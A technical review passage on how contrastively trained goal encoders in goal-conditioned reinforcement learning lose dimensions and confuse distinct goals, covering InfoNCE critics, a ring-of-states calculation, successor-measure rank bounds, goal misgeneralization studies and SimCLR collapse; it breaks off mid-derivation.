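# Dimensional collapse and goal aliasing in contrastively learned goal encoders

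## Goal encoders, contrastive training and how two goals can be confused

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a single agent learns to reach many targets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, so a new task needs a new reward. A goal-conditioned agent takes the target as an input along with its observation of the world. The target may be a pair of coordinates, a photograph of a tidy table or the joint angles of a robot.

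Many such agents contain a goal encoder, a neural network written ψ(g) that turns the goal g into a vector, a list of numbers. If the encoder gives two different goals the same or nearly the same vector, any part of the agent that uses the vector cannot distinguish them, and the agent may travel efficiently to the wrong one. This risk depends a good deal on how the encoder is trained. One common training method is contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones.

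### How contrastive RL works

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, showed that contrastive learning can serve by itself as a goal-reaching algorithm, with no hand-written reward. They define the reward for goal g as the probability of being at g at the next step, scaled by 1 − γ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes late arrivals count for less. Under this reward, the expected return of an action equals the probability of finding the agent at g at a randomly chosen later moment. The algorithm can therefore judge an action by estimating this probability, and contrastive learning is good at estimating ratios of probabilities.

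In each training step, the algorithm picks a state s and the action a that the agent took there from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past trajectories. It then draws a number of steps from a geometric distribution (about a hundred on average with γ = 0.99) and looks up the state that the same trajectory reached that many steps later. This later state serves as the goal and is the true partner of the pair (s, a). The algorithm repeats this for a whole batch, which contained 256 pairs in the original experiments. For any given pair, the later states of the other 255 items serve as the negatives, or mismatched candidates, so the algorithm doesn't need to sample negatives separately.

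Two networks turn these items into vectors, φ(s,a) for the state-action pair and ψ(g) for the goal, with 64 numbers each in most of the original experiments. The critic, the function that scores how well an action leads to a goal, is their inner product:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

A batch of B items gives a B × B table of scores with the true partners on the diagonal. The InfoNCE loss is

L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ]

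The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right answer in a multiple-choice question with B options. Training lowers the loss by raising each diagonal score relative to the other scores in its row.

The main algorithm of Eysenbach and colleagues classifies every cell in the table as yes or no, and an appendix derives the InfoNCE version. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) adds a second term that runs down the columns (given this goal, which state-action pair led to it?) and scores pairs by the distance between the two vectors instead of the inner product. Confusing two goals raises the loss along a row, because the wrong goal ties with the right one, and down a column, because the pairs that led to one goal score just as well for the other.

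With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the yes-or-no version arrives at

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Here p(g | s, a) is the chance that g appears later, given that the agent took action a in state s, and p(g) is the chance that g appears in the data overall. The score measures how much more likely g is after that action than it usually is. A score of 0 means that the action carries no information about g, and a score of 2.3 means that g is about ten times as likely as usual.

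InfoNCE determines this score only up to a normalizing term. In the row-wise form, the term may depend on the state and action, which could make a poor action look good, so Eysenbach and colleagues add a small penalty that keeps it close to constant. In the column-wise form, the term depends only on the goal, and *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) notes that it therefore doesn't affect which action scores highest. In both forms, p(g | s, a) describes the behaviour in the buffer, whatever goals the agent was pursuing at the time, so the critic estimates the value of an average over many policies rather than the value of the policy for g.

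The policy, or actor, is a third network that takes a state and a goal and proposes an action. Training adjusts its weights to raise the critic's score f(s, a, g). Eysenbach and colleagues train the policy on goals drawn at random from the buffer. When they used only goals from the same trajectory's future, results were consistently poor, perhaps because the policy then trained only on easy goals. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use future states, so this choice is not settled. The algorithm alternates between fitting the critic, improving the policy and collecting new trajectories.

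### Collapse and aliasing

Real encoders fall short of the best possible critic in ways that researchers first catalogued in image recognition. The crudest is complete collapse, in which every input receives the same vector. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described a milder pattern and named it dimensional collapse, in which the vectors differ but fill only a lower-dimensional part of the available space. Negatives protect against complete collapse. If all goals share one vector, every option in the multiple-choice question ties and the InfoNCE loss is log B, about 5.5 for a batch of 256, and almost any difference between the goal vectors would lower it. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) found that negatives do not protect against dimensional collapse.

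Suppose a wheeled robot moves on a square floor, a goal is a position (x, y) in metres, and the encoder outputs two numbers. If ψ(x, y) = (0, 0) for every position, the encoder has collapsed completely. If instead ψ(x, y) = (x, 0), the vectors vary but all lie on a line, which is dimensional collapse. The goals (3, 5) and (3, 1) then both receive the vector (3, 0). This is goal aliasing, in which two different goals have identical or nearly identical vectors. Aliasing is harmful if the two goals require different actions from at least one state. It is harmful here because a robot at (3, 3) must drive north to reach (3, 5) and south to reach (3, 1).

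Collapse and aliasing often occur together, but neither implies the other. An encoder that computes (x, x²) spreads its vectors along a curve and uses both dimensions, but it maps (3, 5) and (3, 1) to the same vector. If an encoder with 64 outputs copies x and y into two of them and leaves the rest at zero, it has collapsed badly by the definition, but it still maps every position on the floor to a different vector. A low effective rank, which is a count of the dimensions the encoder really uses, is therefore at most a warning sign of aliasing.

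Training can let an encoder drop y because the loss penalizes only confusions that occur in the batches. If a batch contains (3, 5) as the true partner and (3, 1) as a negative, an encoder that ignores y scores them equally. The model can then give the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that item is at least log 2, about 0.69. If almost all the negatives differ from the true partner in x, such ties are rare and ignoring y adds little to the average loss.

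"Goal aliasing" is not yet a standard term. It is adapted from "state aliasing", which *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) defines as the conflation of two or more distinct states in a model's representation space, crediting Andrew McCallum's 1996 work. El Asri and Trischler use McCallum's maze of three states. Going right from the start gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to a state where going right again gives 0.7. Going left from the start gives −0.7 and leads to a state where going right gives 1. The best plan is left, then right, for a total reward of 0.3. An agent that merges the second and third states cannot learn that one is worth more than the other, and it settles on going right twice, for a total of 0.2. With a basic training method, one type of recurrent network failed in this way in 14 of 50 runs and another in 10 of 50.

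The two dead ends have the same best action, but merging them still did harm one step earlier. Merging goals does not cause this problem. If one action gives the best chance of reaching each of two goals, it also gives the best chance of reaching either, so merging goals that have the same best actions in every state does no harm.

The terminology could still change. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses "goal-policy aliasing" for distinct goals that produce the same behaviour. That term describes what an observer sees, whereas goal aliasing in the robot example is a property of the vectors. A poor policy can make an agent behave identically for two goals whose vectors are far apart.

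### Two routes from the encoder to behaviour

In standard contrastive RL, the policy receives the raw goal, and only the critic uses the encoder ψ. Aliasing therefore affects the policy through the critic's scores. When ψ maps two goals to the same vector, the critic compares φ(s,a) with that vector for both, so an action that leads to the wrong goal scores as highly as one that leads to the right goal. If the toy robot starts at (0, 1) and is told to go to (3, 5), the critic can learn at most how likely the robot is to end up at x = 3, because the encoder keeps only the x-coordinate. The quickest way there ends at (3, 1), so a robot that follows the critic's scores drives straight to (3, 1) and stays there.

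The policy network in this arrangement receives both coordinates, so it could act differently for the two goals if some part of its training favored this. When Eysenbach and colleagues train on a fixed dataset, they add a term that pulls the policy, given the raw goal, toward the actions recorded in the data. That term bypasses the encoder, so in principle it can separate goals that the critic confuses.

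Goals can also be confused when the policy itself receives ψ(g) instead of g. Two aliased goals then give the policy the same input, so in every state it produces the same action probabilities for both. Further training of the policy cannot change this while the encoder stays fixed.

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) note that raw coordinates can mislead. If a goal is behind a wall, for example, the coordinate difference points through the wall. They encode both the current position and the target with the critic's goal encoder, then give the policy the direction and distance from one vector to the other. On PusherEasy, where a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a target, mean success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%. A raw-goal policy widened to the same number of parameters reached only 4.7%, so the gain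 did not come from the larger network. Their method had a higher success rate than standard contrastive RL on seven of nine tasks.

The drawback is that the policy depends on the encoder at every step. If the encoder maps the agent's current position and its goal to the same vector, the direction and distance are both zero, which is the input the policy receives when it reaches the goal. The critic uses the same encoder, so this confusion can affect the policy and the critic at once. The same holds for the planner of Park and colleagues, whose policy receives each intermediate waypoint only as a vector.

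### Harmless merging, breakdown and competent error

Some merging is desirable. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) require a goal code to keep enough information for an optimal policy and to discard anything irrelevant to reaching the goal. For example, two camera images of the same arm pose with different background noise should receive the same vector. Park et al. represent a goal by its distance in time from every other state, and prove that this ideal code meets both requirements. El Asri and Trischler saw a different kind of harmless merging in a run that had found the best plan. The representations of the two dead ends drifted back together, which had no consequence because the agent no longer visited one of them.

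When merging does harm, the agent may break down and circle, get stuck or act at random, or it may travel skilfully to the wrong place. Success rates don't distinguish between these failures. Eysenbach and colleagues took an agent trained to push an object to a target from camera images and changed the colour of the table from white to yellow. Success fell from 78% to 0%. They suggest this happened because the table fills a large share of the pixels, which is plausible, but the agent would score zero whether the arm flailed or delivered the object neatly to the wrong spot.

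The competent kind of error is called goal misgeneralization. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end, but at test time the experimenters put it in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

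Their formal definition requires that a policy earn low reward in a new environment and that its trajectories there look more like those of an agent optimizing some reward than like the output of an unoptimized mechanism. In a small gridworld, they could compute both likelihoods. A policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. They add that "goal" means the behaviour that a policy appears to optimize, not just a goal state given to it. This distinction is easy to miss in a setting where every command is a goal state.

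Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, contrast the two kinds of failure within one environment. An agent must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learns to follow an expert bot that does so. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot faithfully and accumulated negative reward. Random behaviour would have scored around zero, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the definition almost unchanged in a study of more than 100 training pipelines.

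Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. This condition is hard to apply to aliased goals, because a policy that receives the same vector for two commands cannot obey both without further training. However, Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it could learn to perform the task well with little tuning compared with learning from scratch. An agent that walks well but confuses two destinations therefore qualifies if briefly retraining the encoder would fix the confusion, but probably doesn't if the encoder would have to relearn its visual features from scratch. Both definitions also concern new situations, so they exclude an agent that goes to the wrong place on its training goals, which is a failure visible during training. The aliasing that leads to goal misgeneralization has little effect on performance during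 training. It matters later, when someone commands a goal and the agent can also reach another goal that the encoder confuses with it.

It takes a direct check to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that breaks down. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures both the true reward and how well the policy does on a suspected substitute goal that played no part in training. The equivalent test for aliased goals is to count how often the agent reaches the look-alike goal.

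### Why an explicit goal does not rule this out

The CoinRun agent received no goal as an input. It learned from rewards alone, and the rewards were the same for "reach the coin" and "reach the end". A goal-conditioned agent seems safer because its input specifies the goal.

A contrastive agent is safer to a degree, because it trains on many different goals, which amounts to moving the coin all the time. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agent went for it far more often. But variety helps only with differences that the encoder preserves. The command contains the full goal, while the critic, and in some designs the policy, works from ψ(g). Training may teach the agent to reach g, or to reach any state whose vector matches that of g. The states used as goals in training are ones the agent did reach, so they satisfy both descriptions.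 *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the general situation in which two goals lead to indistinguishable behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the distinction to agents that plan toward explicit targets. For these agents, competence means being able to carry out a target, which is separate from whether the target is valid. An estimator can reject bad targets before the agent acts on them. This protects against aliasing only if the estimator evaluates targets without using the faulty encoder. Otherwise, a look-alike passes the check as easily as the goal does.

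The agent must also do more than behave differently for every command. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider an interface rewired so that each goal reliably produces the outcome of a different goal. An observer could still infer the user's chosen goal from each trajectory exactly as well as before the rewiring, but no user would get what they asked for.

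## How many dimensions a contrastive encoder needs to tell goals apart

An encoder that minimized the contrastive loss perfectly would merge very few goals, and almost none that call for different actions. Real encoders merge more, often because they have too few dimensions. How many they need depends on how close together the goals are and how much error the agent can tolerate near its target.

### What a perfect encoder merges

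Suppose that ψ(g₁) = ψ(g₂), so the critic scores the two goals alike for every state and action. Under the column-wise loss, the optimal score is log p(g | s, a) minus a term that depends only on the goal. Equal scores therefore mean that

p(g₁ | s, a) = κ · p(g₂ | s, a) for every (s, a)

with a single constant κ. An action that doubles the chance of reaching g₁ also doubles the chance of reaching g₂, so both goals rank the available actions in the same order. The row-wise loss leads to the same result. Its extra term depends on the state and action, so it appears on both sides of the equation and cancels.

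Images that show the same arm pose and differ only in random background noise meet this condition, because they appear in a fixed ratio whatever the arm does.

The condition is very strict in a finite environment. Suppose one fixed policy collected the data and tried every action in every state. Let P be the table of one-step probabilities from each (s, a) to each next state, and let P_π be the state-to-state table under the policy, which averages the rows of P over actions. The table of long-run chances is then (1 − γ) P (I − γP_π)⁻¹. Let v be the vector with 1 at g₁, −κ at g₂ and 0 elsewhere. The proportionality means this table multiplied by v gives zero. If w = (I − γP_π)⁻¹v, then Pw = 0, so P_π w = 0 as well. Since v = w − γP_π w, we get v = w and therefore Pv = 0. This means every action in every state leads to g₁ on the next step κ times as often as to g₂. These one-step odds do not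 depend on the policy, so no policy, including the optimal one, can favour one of these goals over the other.

This argument has some gaps when applied to real training data. For example, a lift might have a button for each floor and one more that picks a floor at random. If the data contain only presses of the random button, floors 2 and 3 come up equally often after every recorded action, so a perfect encoder may merge them, even though the unpressed floor buttons would separate them. A replay buffer also mixes the behaviour of many policies, so two goals could be in proportion on average but not under any single policy, and the optimal policy may need different actions for them. If a goal never appears in the data, the loss doesn't constrain its vector.

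Even a perfect encoder can give two goals nearly the same vector. The difference between their scores is φ(s, a) · (ψ(g₁) − ψ(g₂)), which is usually small when the goal vectors are close. A perfect critic would still rank the actions correctly for each goal, but a small error could reverse the ranking.

Harmful aliasing between goals that the data cover well therefore occurs only when conditions are not ideal. The encoder may have too few dimensions, the negatives may rarely include the confusable goal, the data may be scarce, or the network may fit the data poorly. Training can also leave some of the encoder's dimensions unused, as happens in image encoders.

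### A ring of 20 goals

A small example shows what is lost first when dimensions are scarce. Twenty states form a ring, and an agent steps one place clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. Let M(s, g) be the chance of finding the agent at g at a random later moment if it starts at s, with γ = 0.9 and the present counted as step zero. By symmetry, the eigenvectors of the table M are waves around the ring. A wave with k full cycles has the eigenvalue

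λ_k = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9 cos(2πk/20))

The constant wave has eigenvalue 1. The two waves with one cycle (a sine and a cosine) have eigenvalue 0.694, those with two cycles have 0.368, and those with three have 0.212. The eigenvalues keep falling, to 0.053 for the wave that alternates from one state to the next.

Now give every state a vector such that ψ(s) · ψ(g) = M(s, g). An exact match takes 20 dimensions. With fewer, the best approximation in the least-squares sense keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues, which are the broadest ones. The cosine similarity between two goal vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) then depends on the number of dimensions and on how far apart the goals are:

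| Dimensions | 1 step apart | 5 steps apart | 10 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With one dimension, the goal embeddings collapse completely. Three dimensions clearly separate opposite sides of the ring, but the embeddings of neighbouring goals are still almost parallel. Even with 11 dimensions, they are much closer than they should be.

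Reducing the number of dimensions affects the agent's behaviour at the last step before the goal. With all 20 dimensions, the score is 0.229 at the goal and 0.144 one place away, so stepping onto the goal gains 0.086. With three dimensions, that step gains only 0.003, about 25 times less. There is no such loss farther away. Five places from the goal, a step in the right direction gains 0.013 with 20 dimensions and 0.021 with three. If the critic's errors are around 0.01, the three-dimensional agent will get close to the goal but won't reliably prefer it to the place next to it.

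The three-dimensional code still gives every goal its own vector, so an agent that made no errors would reach its goal. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, show that two dimensions are enough for this on a ring of any size. They place the goals evenly on a circle and score each action by the cosine of the angle between the resulting state and the goal. If the agent can step left, step right or stay put, the correct action always scores highest. The same construction needs 2n dimensions for a grid that wraps around in n directions. The last step to the goal raises the score by 0.049 on a ring of 20 states but by only 0.00002 on a ring of 1,000, so a trained network would need extreme precision to benefit from the two-dimensional code on a large ring.

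The ring example factorizes visit probabilities, but the inner product in contrastive RL fits the logarithm of a probability ratio (*Three Steps at a Time*, 2026). Repeating the calculation with logarithms gives a milder result, with the gain from the last step falling from 0.47 with all dimensions to about 0.09 with three. Neither calculation models training, and InfoNCE doesn't minimize squared error, so these numbers indicate a tendency but don't predict what a given network will learn.

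The length of the vectors can also limit a critic. The hyperspherical encoder of Park and colleagues gives every vector length 1, so its scores lie between −1 and 1. For any one goal, the critic can therefore represent a ratio of at most e², about 7.4, between the most and least favourable starting points. On the ring, the true ratio between starting at the goal and starting opposite it is about 53, so the critic could not reach the optimum that their analysis assumes, however many dimensions it had.

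### Why the first few steps take so many dimensions

The ring is not a special case. The table M, up to a constant factor, is known as the successor measure, and many methods assume that a few dimensions can approximate it well. Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, show that this assumption is wrong in general. Their argument uses singular values, which measure how much each successive dimension contributes to a table. For a policy with transition table P_π, every singular value of the successor measure (I − γP_π)⁻¹ is at least 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 this floor is 0.53, so no dimension is negligible, however many states there are. (Multiplied by 0.1 to match the scale of the ring example, the floor is 0.053, exactly the smallest eigenvalue there.)

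The minimum number of dimensions is set by the earliest time steps. At step zero the agent is in exactly one place, and representing that exactly for n possible places takes n dimensions. Dubail and colleagues therefore define a shifted successor measure, P_π^k (I − γP_π)⁻¹, which leaves out the agent's position during the first k steps. Its singular values can't exceed those of P_π^k divided by 1 − γ. As k grows, the agent's position depends less on exactly where it started, and many of these singular values can shrink towards zero.

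Their main theorem bounds the total error of an estimate of the shifted measure that is built from sampled transitions and cut down to r dimensions. The error is at most the sum of two terms, one from limited data and one from the discarded dimensions. The second term equals the square root of σ_{r+1} · ξ, where σ_{r+1} is the largest discarded singular value. ξ is large if the table has many sizeable singular values or if they depend heavily on a few particular states. When ξ is small, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of state-action pairs; otherwise it would grow with the square of that number.

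A second theorem covers a random walker moving through four rooms with narrow connections between them. If the walker's position within each room quickly becomes almost independent of where it started in that room, a modest shift brings P_π^k very close to a table of rank four, with one dimension per room. For rooms of n well-connected states, the required shift grows like log n, while it takes on the order of n log n steps for the walker's current room to become almost independent of its starting room. Four dimensions are then enough to predict which room the walker will be in later, but they contain almost no information about which of two points in the same room it started from.

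Dubail and colleagues tested goal-reaching in a maze with 104 discrete states and four actions. They computed the successor measure of a uniformly random policy, shifted it by k steps, kept r dimensions and had the agent take the action with the highest resulting value. They measured how often the agent reached the exact goal and how often it reached any state within two steps of it. With the true successor measure, a shift improved performance, especially when r was small and under the looser criterion. When they learned the measure from data, large shifts reduced performance because events further in the future are harder to estimate. With 40 dimensions, a shift of three steps worked best across different amounts of data.

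Throwing away information helps an agent reach its goal because the encoder has a limited number of dimensions, and detail about the first few steps takes up space that could hold detail about the route. An agent that gets lost on the way never benefits from the local detail. The shift therefore gives priority to the route. The authors note that it removes local information and suggest combining it with a separate estimate of local transitions, which would be the natural way to stop the encoder from confusing neighbours.

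These experiments did not train a contrastive encoder, but the sampling in contrastive RL tends to have a similar effect. With γ = 0.99, only about 5% of positive goals lie within five steps of their state, so the encoder learns mostly from long routes and gets relatively few examples that help it distinguish neighboring places.

### Blurred goals in forward-backward representations

In 2021, Touati and Ollivier had already seen agents stop beside their goals. Their forward-backward method learns two networks, F(s, a, z) and B(s′), whose inner product approximates how often the policy labelled z will visit s′. To send the agent to a goal g, the user sets z = B(g), so B is a goal encoder whose output goes directly to the policy. Unlike a contrastive encoder, B is trained by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction to agree with the prediction one step later.

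They expected a small number of dimensions d to preserve long-range behaviour and blur local detail, for the same reason that broad waves survive on the ring. In a gridworld with four rooms, heatmaps of the learned values were visibly blurrier at d = 25 than at d = 75. Performance also dropped at d = 25, where the agent often made a mild competent error: it crossed the maze correctly but stopped right next to its goal. It earned nothing there because the reward was nonzero only on the exact goal square.

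The same method also did well with a small code, using about 100 dimensions to navigate the video game Ms. Pacman from screen images. Performance rose steadily with d, and the best setting matched a standard goal-conditioned method. The goals were 148 positions on the screen, and success meant coming within a set distance of the target. This tolerance matters when comparing results, because an encoder that confuses neighbouring goals can still score well if the test accepts either.

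In theory, the number of dimensions needed varies widely with what the code has to do. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that exact forward-backward representations need at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer, the error in the predicted optimal value is arbitrarily large for some reward functions. In continuous spaces, the required number is infinite, so no finite network can meet it.

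That result covers every possible reward, and goal-reaching is a much smaller family of tasks. Touati and Ollivier observe that for goals alone, B just needs to give each state its own vector, which typically takes only as many dimensions as the state space has. There is then an F that makes the policy for every goal optimal, though they cannot show that training finds it. In principle, a robot on a flat floor could therefore manage with two numbers per goal, while reproducing all visit probabilities exactly would take infinitely many. Trained encoders with 64 or 256 outputs lie between these extremes, and theory doesn't determine how many outputs are enough for a given maze.

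### Coding a goal by its distances

*Dual Goal Representations* first defines an ideal code without limiting its size, so the code can list a goal's distance from every state. Park and colleagues define the distance from s to g as d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g), where V* is the optimal value. In a deterministic environment, this distance is the length of the shortest path.

Their proof that the list is sufficient is short. Given a list of distances f, the policy chooses the action that maximizes the average of γ^f(s′) over possible next states s′. If f is the true list for g, then γ^f(s′) equals the optimal value of s′, so the chosen action is optimal for g. The list also discards noise, because any state is equally far from two observations of the same underlying state, so both observations get the same code.

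The exact list of distances always gives two different states different codes, because the distance from g₁ to itself is zero and the distance from g₁ to g₂ is greater than zero. These distances describe optimal behaviour, whereas the contrastive critic reflects the behaviour of the policy that collected the data. Deliberately corrupting the exact codes is therefore a clean way to study goal confusion, since any error in them comes from the corruption.

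In practice nobody can store a distance from every state, so Park and colleagues learn a goal vector φ(g) of 256 numbers (64 in the simplest mazes) whose inner product with a state vector approximates a transformed distance. This brings back the question of dimensions. Their training method is a form of value learning and not contrastive, but they compare it with a contrastive goal encoder called TRA, which learns from the temporal order of states in the data with a symmetric InfoNCE loss. They fed each code to three different learning algorithms on 13 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over all the tasks and for one medium-sized point maze:

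| Algorithm that uses the code | Tasks | Raw goal | TRA (contrastive) | Distance-based code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | All 13 | 34 | 15 | 41 |
| Value learning | Point maze | 78 | 3 | 76 |
| Contrastive RL | All 13 | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Contrastive RL | Point maze | 30 | 32 | 33 |
| Imitation of the data | All 13 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Imitation of the data | Point maze | 63 | 77 | 73 |

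The 3% in the point maze looks like a severe case of confused goals, since the same algorithm reaches 78% with raw coordinates. But the contrastive code did slightly better than raw coordinates when contrastive RL used it, and the encoder received no corrections from the downstream algorithm in either case. An encoder that had merged most of the maze would have failed with both. The code probably contained the position in a form that the value learner could not use well. (The 77% under imitation is weaker evidence, because there the downstream training also adjusted the encoder.)

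Results on two puzzles with camera images also call for caution. Every learned goal code, including the distance-based one, scored 0%, while raw images scored 22% and 65%. Park and colleagues suspected that the architecture was the cause. A policy that receives raw images can stack the current and goal images before processing them, which makes corresponding pixels easy to compare, but a separate goal encoder prevents this stacking. When they processed the two images separately without any special goal code, success also fell to 0%. Losing the comparison between images is enough to explain the failure, so the zeros are weak evidence about whether the codes merged any goals.

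A good goal code can also help without adding any information. In a light-switching puzzle on boards of 20 and 24 buttons, the raw board and the exact distance list both give each board its own code. Park and colleagues replaced the raw board with its distances from 64 random boards, for both the current state and the goal. The agent learned faster and solved more puzzles than with the raw board. Telling goals apart is necessary, but the learner must also be able to work out the right action from the code.

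### Shallow critics and walls

An encoder with enough outputs may still be too simple to compute the right vectors. In a maze, two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in coordinates but far apart in travel time, so the encoder has to map nearby coordinates to distant vectors.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, varied network depth in contrastive RL, using a critic that scores goals by the distance between the state-action vector and the goal vector. In one maze, a four-legged robot must first move away from its goal to get round a wall. With 4 layers, the usual depth in earlier work, the critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even on the wrong side of the wall. With 64 layers, the high scores followed the corridor. An agent guided by the shallow critic may therefore press against the wall beside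 its goal. This can happen even if the goal has its own distinct vector, because the critic's scores don't reflect how the places around the goal connect.

Deeper networks also performed much better overall. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied performance by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 on long mazes and by more than 50 on some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The main comparisons deepened the policy along with both critic networks, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the encoder. When Wang and colleagues scaled the policy and critic separately, a deeper critic helped more on a pushing task and a deeper policy helped more in a large maze.

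Deep agents also explore better, and the better data they collect could alone explain the gains. An experiment separated the effects of exploration and expressive power by having one agent collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network learned from the same buffer. When the collector was deep, the deep learner clearly did better, so expressive power matters independently of the data. Both learners did poorly with data from a shallow collector, because extra layers could not make up for parts of the environment that the data barely covered.

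Wang and colleagues plotted the state-action vectors φ(s, a) along a successful humanoid run. The vectors near the goal formed a tight cluster in the 4-layer network but spread over a curved surface in the 64-layer network. Such clustering would make the last steps hard to score, much as on the ring with three dimensions. The plot is at best suggestive about nearby goals, because it covers one trajectory and shows φ rather than the goal encoder ψ.

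Larger batches, which supply more negatives, made little difference to a 4-layer network on the humanoid task but helped deeper ones. A plausible explanation is that the extra negatives expose more goals that the network confuses, and a shallow network lacks the capacity to tell them apart.

Depth brought little benefit when networks learned from a fixed dataset. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests on a standard offline benchmark, 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate. Deepening only the critic and changing how its final layers were initialized did not help. Why depth matters so much less in this setting is an open question, but the results show that a deeper encoder does not reliably prevent goals from being confused.

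## How contrastive image encoders lose dimensions

An encoder can leave many of its output dimensions unused. The best-known explanation comes from image recognition, where Jing and colleagues studied SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. SimCLR makes two distorted copies, or views, of each photograph by randomly cropping, flipping, blurring and recolouring it. The two views form a positive pair, and the other photographs in the batch supply the negatives.

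The network's encoder turns a view into 2,048 numbers, and a small network called the projector turns those into 128. The loss compares only these 128 numbers. After training, users discard the projector and keep the encoder.

Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet photographs and computed the covariance matrix of its 128-number output vectors for images it had not trained on. The singular values of this matrix measure how much the vectors vary along each of 128 perpendicular directions. Some were practically zero. They plotted this drop but did not count the lost dimensions. To give an idea of the scale, *Self-Supervised Learning with an Information Maximization Criterion* (2022) trained SimCLR with 128 outputs on the small images of CIFAR-10 and found most of the variance in the first 50 directions.

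The number of dimensions an encoder uses depends on details of the loss. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022) found that SimCLR's vectors on ImageNet collapsed to around 256 dimensions. They collapsed to around 64 when the loss used the square of the cosine similarity, and filled almost the whole space when it used the absolute value. Classification accuracy hardly changed, so the lost dimensions were not necessary for this task.

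### Why negatives don't fill the space

In theory, negatives should prevent dimensional collapse. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) cites a theorem by Wang and Isola about encoders whose vectors all have length 1. With unlimited negatives, the InfoNCE loss is lowest when true partners have identical vectors (alignment) and the vectors spread evenly over the sphere (uniformity). An even spread uses every dimension, so an encoder with dimensional collapse has not reached the optimum.

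Training can leave some dimensions unused because each negative pair pushes its two vectors apart only along the line between them. If all the vectors lie on a flat sheet, so do these lines, and no push points out of the sheet. In practice the vectors stick out slightly, and the pushes amplify these small deviations in proportion to their size. The encoder escapes complete collapse if the deviations grow in just one direction, but to avoid dimensional collapse they must grow in every direction.

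Large training steps can worsen dimensional collapse. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) shows that the InfoNCE gradient is zero when all vectors lie on one line through the origin. With a learning rate of 1, strong repulsion from the negatives made the vectors overshoot and end up on such a line.

### Strong augmentation

Jing and colleagues identified two mechanisms that operate even with very small training steps. The first appears in an encoder that consists of a single matrix W, so that an image x receives the vector Wx. Augmentation, the random distortion, adds noise that turns x_i into x_i′. The model scores two vectors by minus half their squared distance, so the loss for image i is

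L_i = ½ |W(x_i′ − x_i)|² + log Z_i

Z_i = exp(−½ |W(x_i′ − x_i)|²) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−½ |W(x_i − x_j)|²)

Let α_ij be the probability that the model gives to image j as the partner of image i, and α_ii the probability that it gives to the right answer. Differentiating the total loss with respect to W shows how gradient descent changes the weights:

dW/dt = W (D − A)

D = Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} α_ij (x_i − x_j)(x_i − x_j)ᵀ

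A = Σ_i (1 − α_ii)(x_i′ − x_i)(x_i′ − x_i)ᵀ

The matrix D describes how different images differ, and A describes how two views of the same image differ. For each image, the weights α_ij of the negatives add up to 1 − α_ii, so both matrices have the same total weight. A direction therefore grows if images differ more along it from their negatives than from their own augmented views. The negatives that the model most easily mistakes for the partner have the largest weights.

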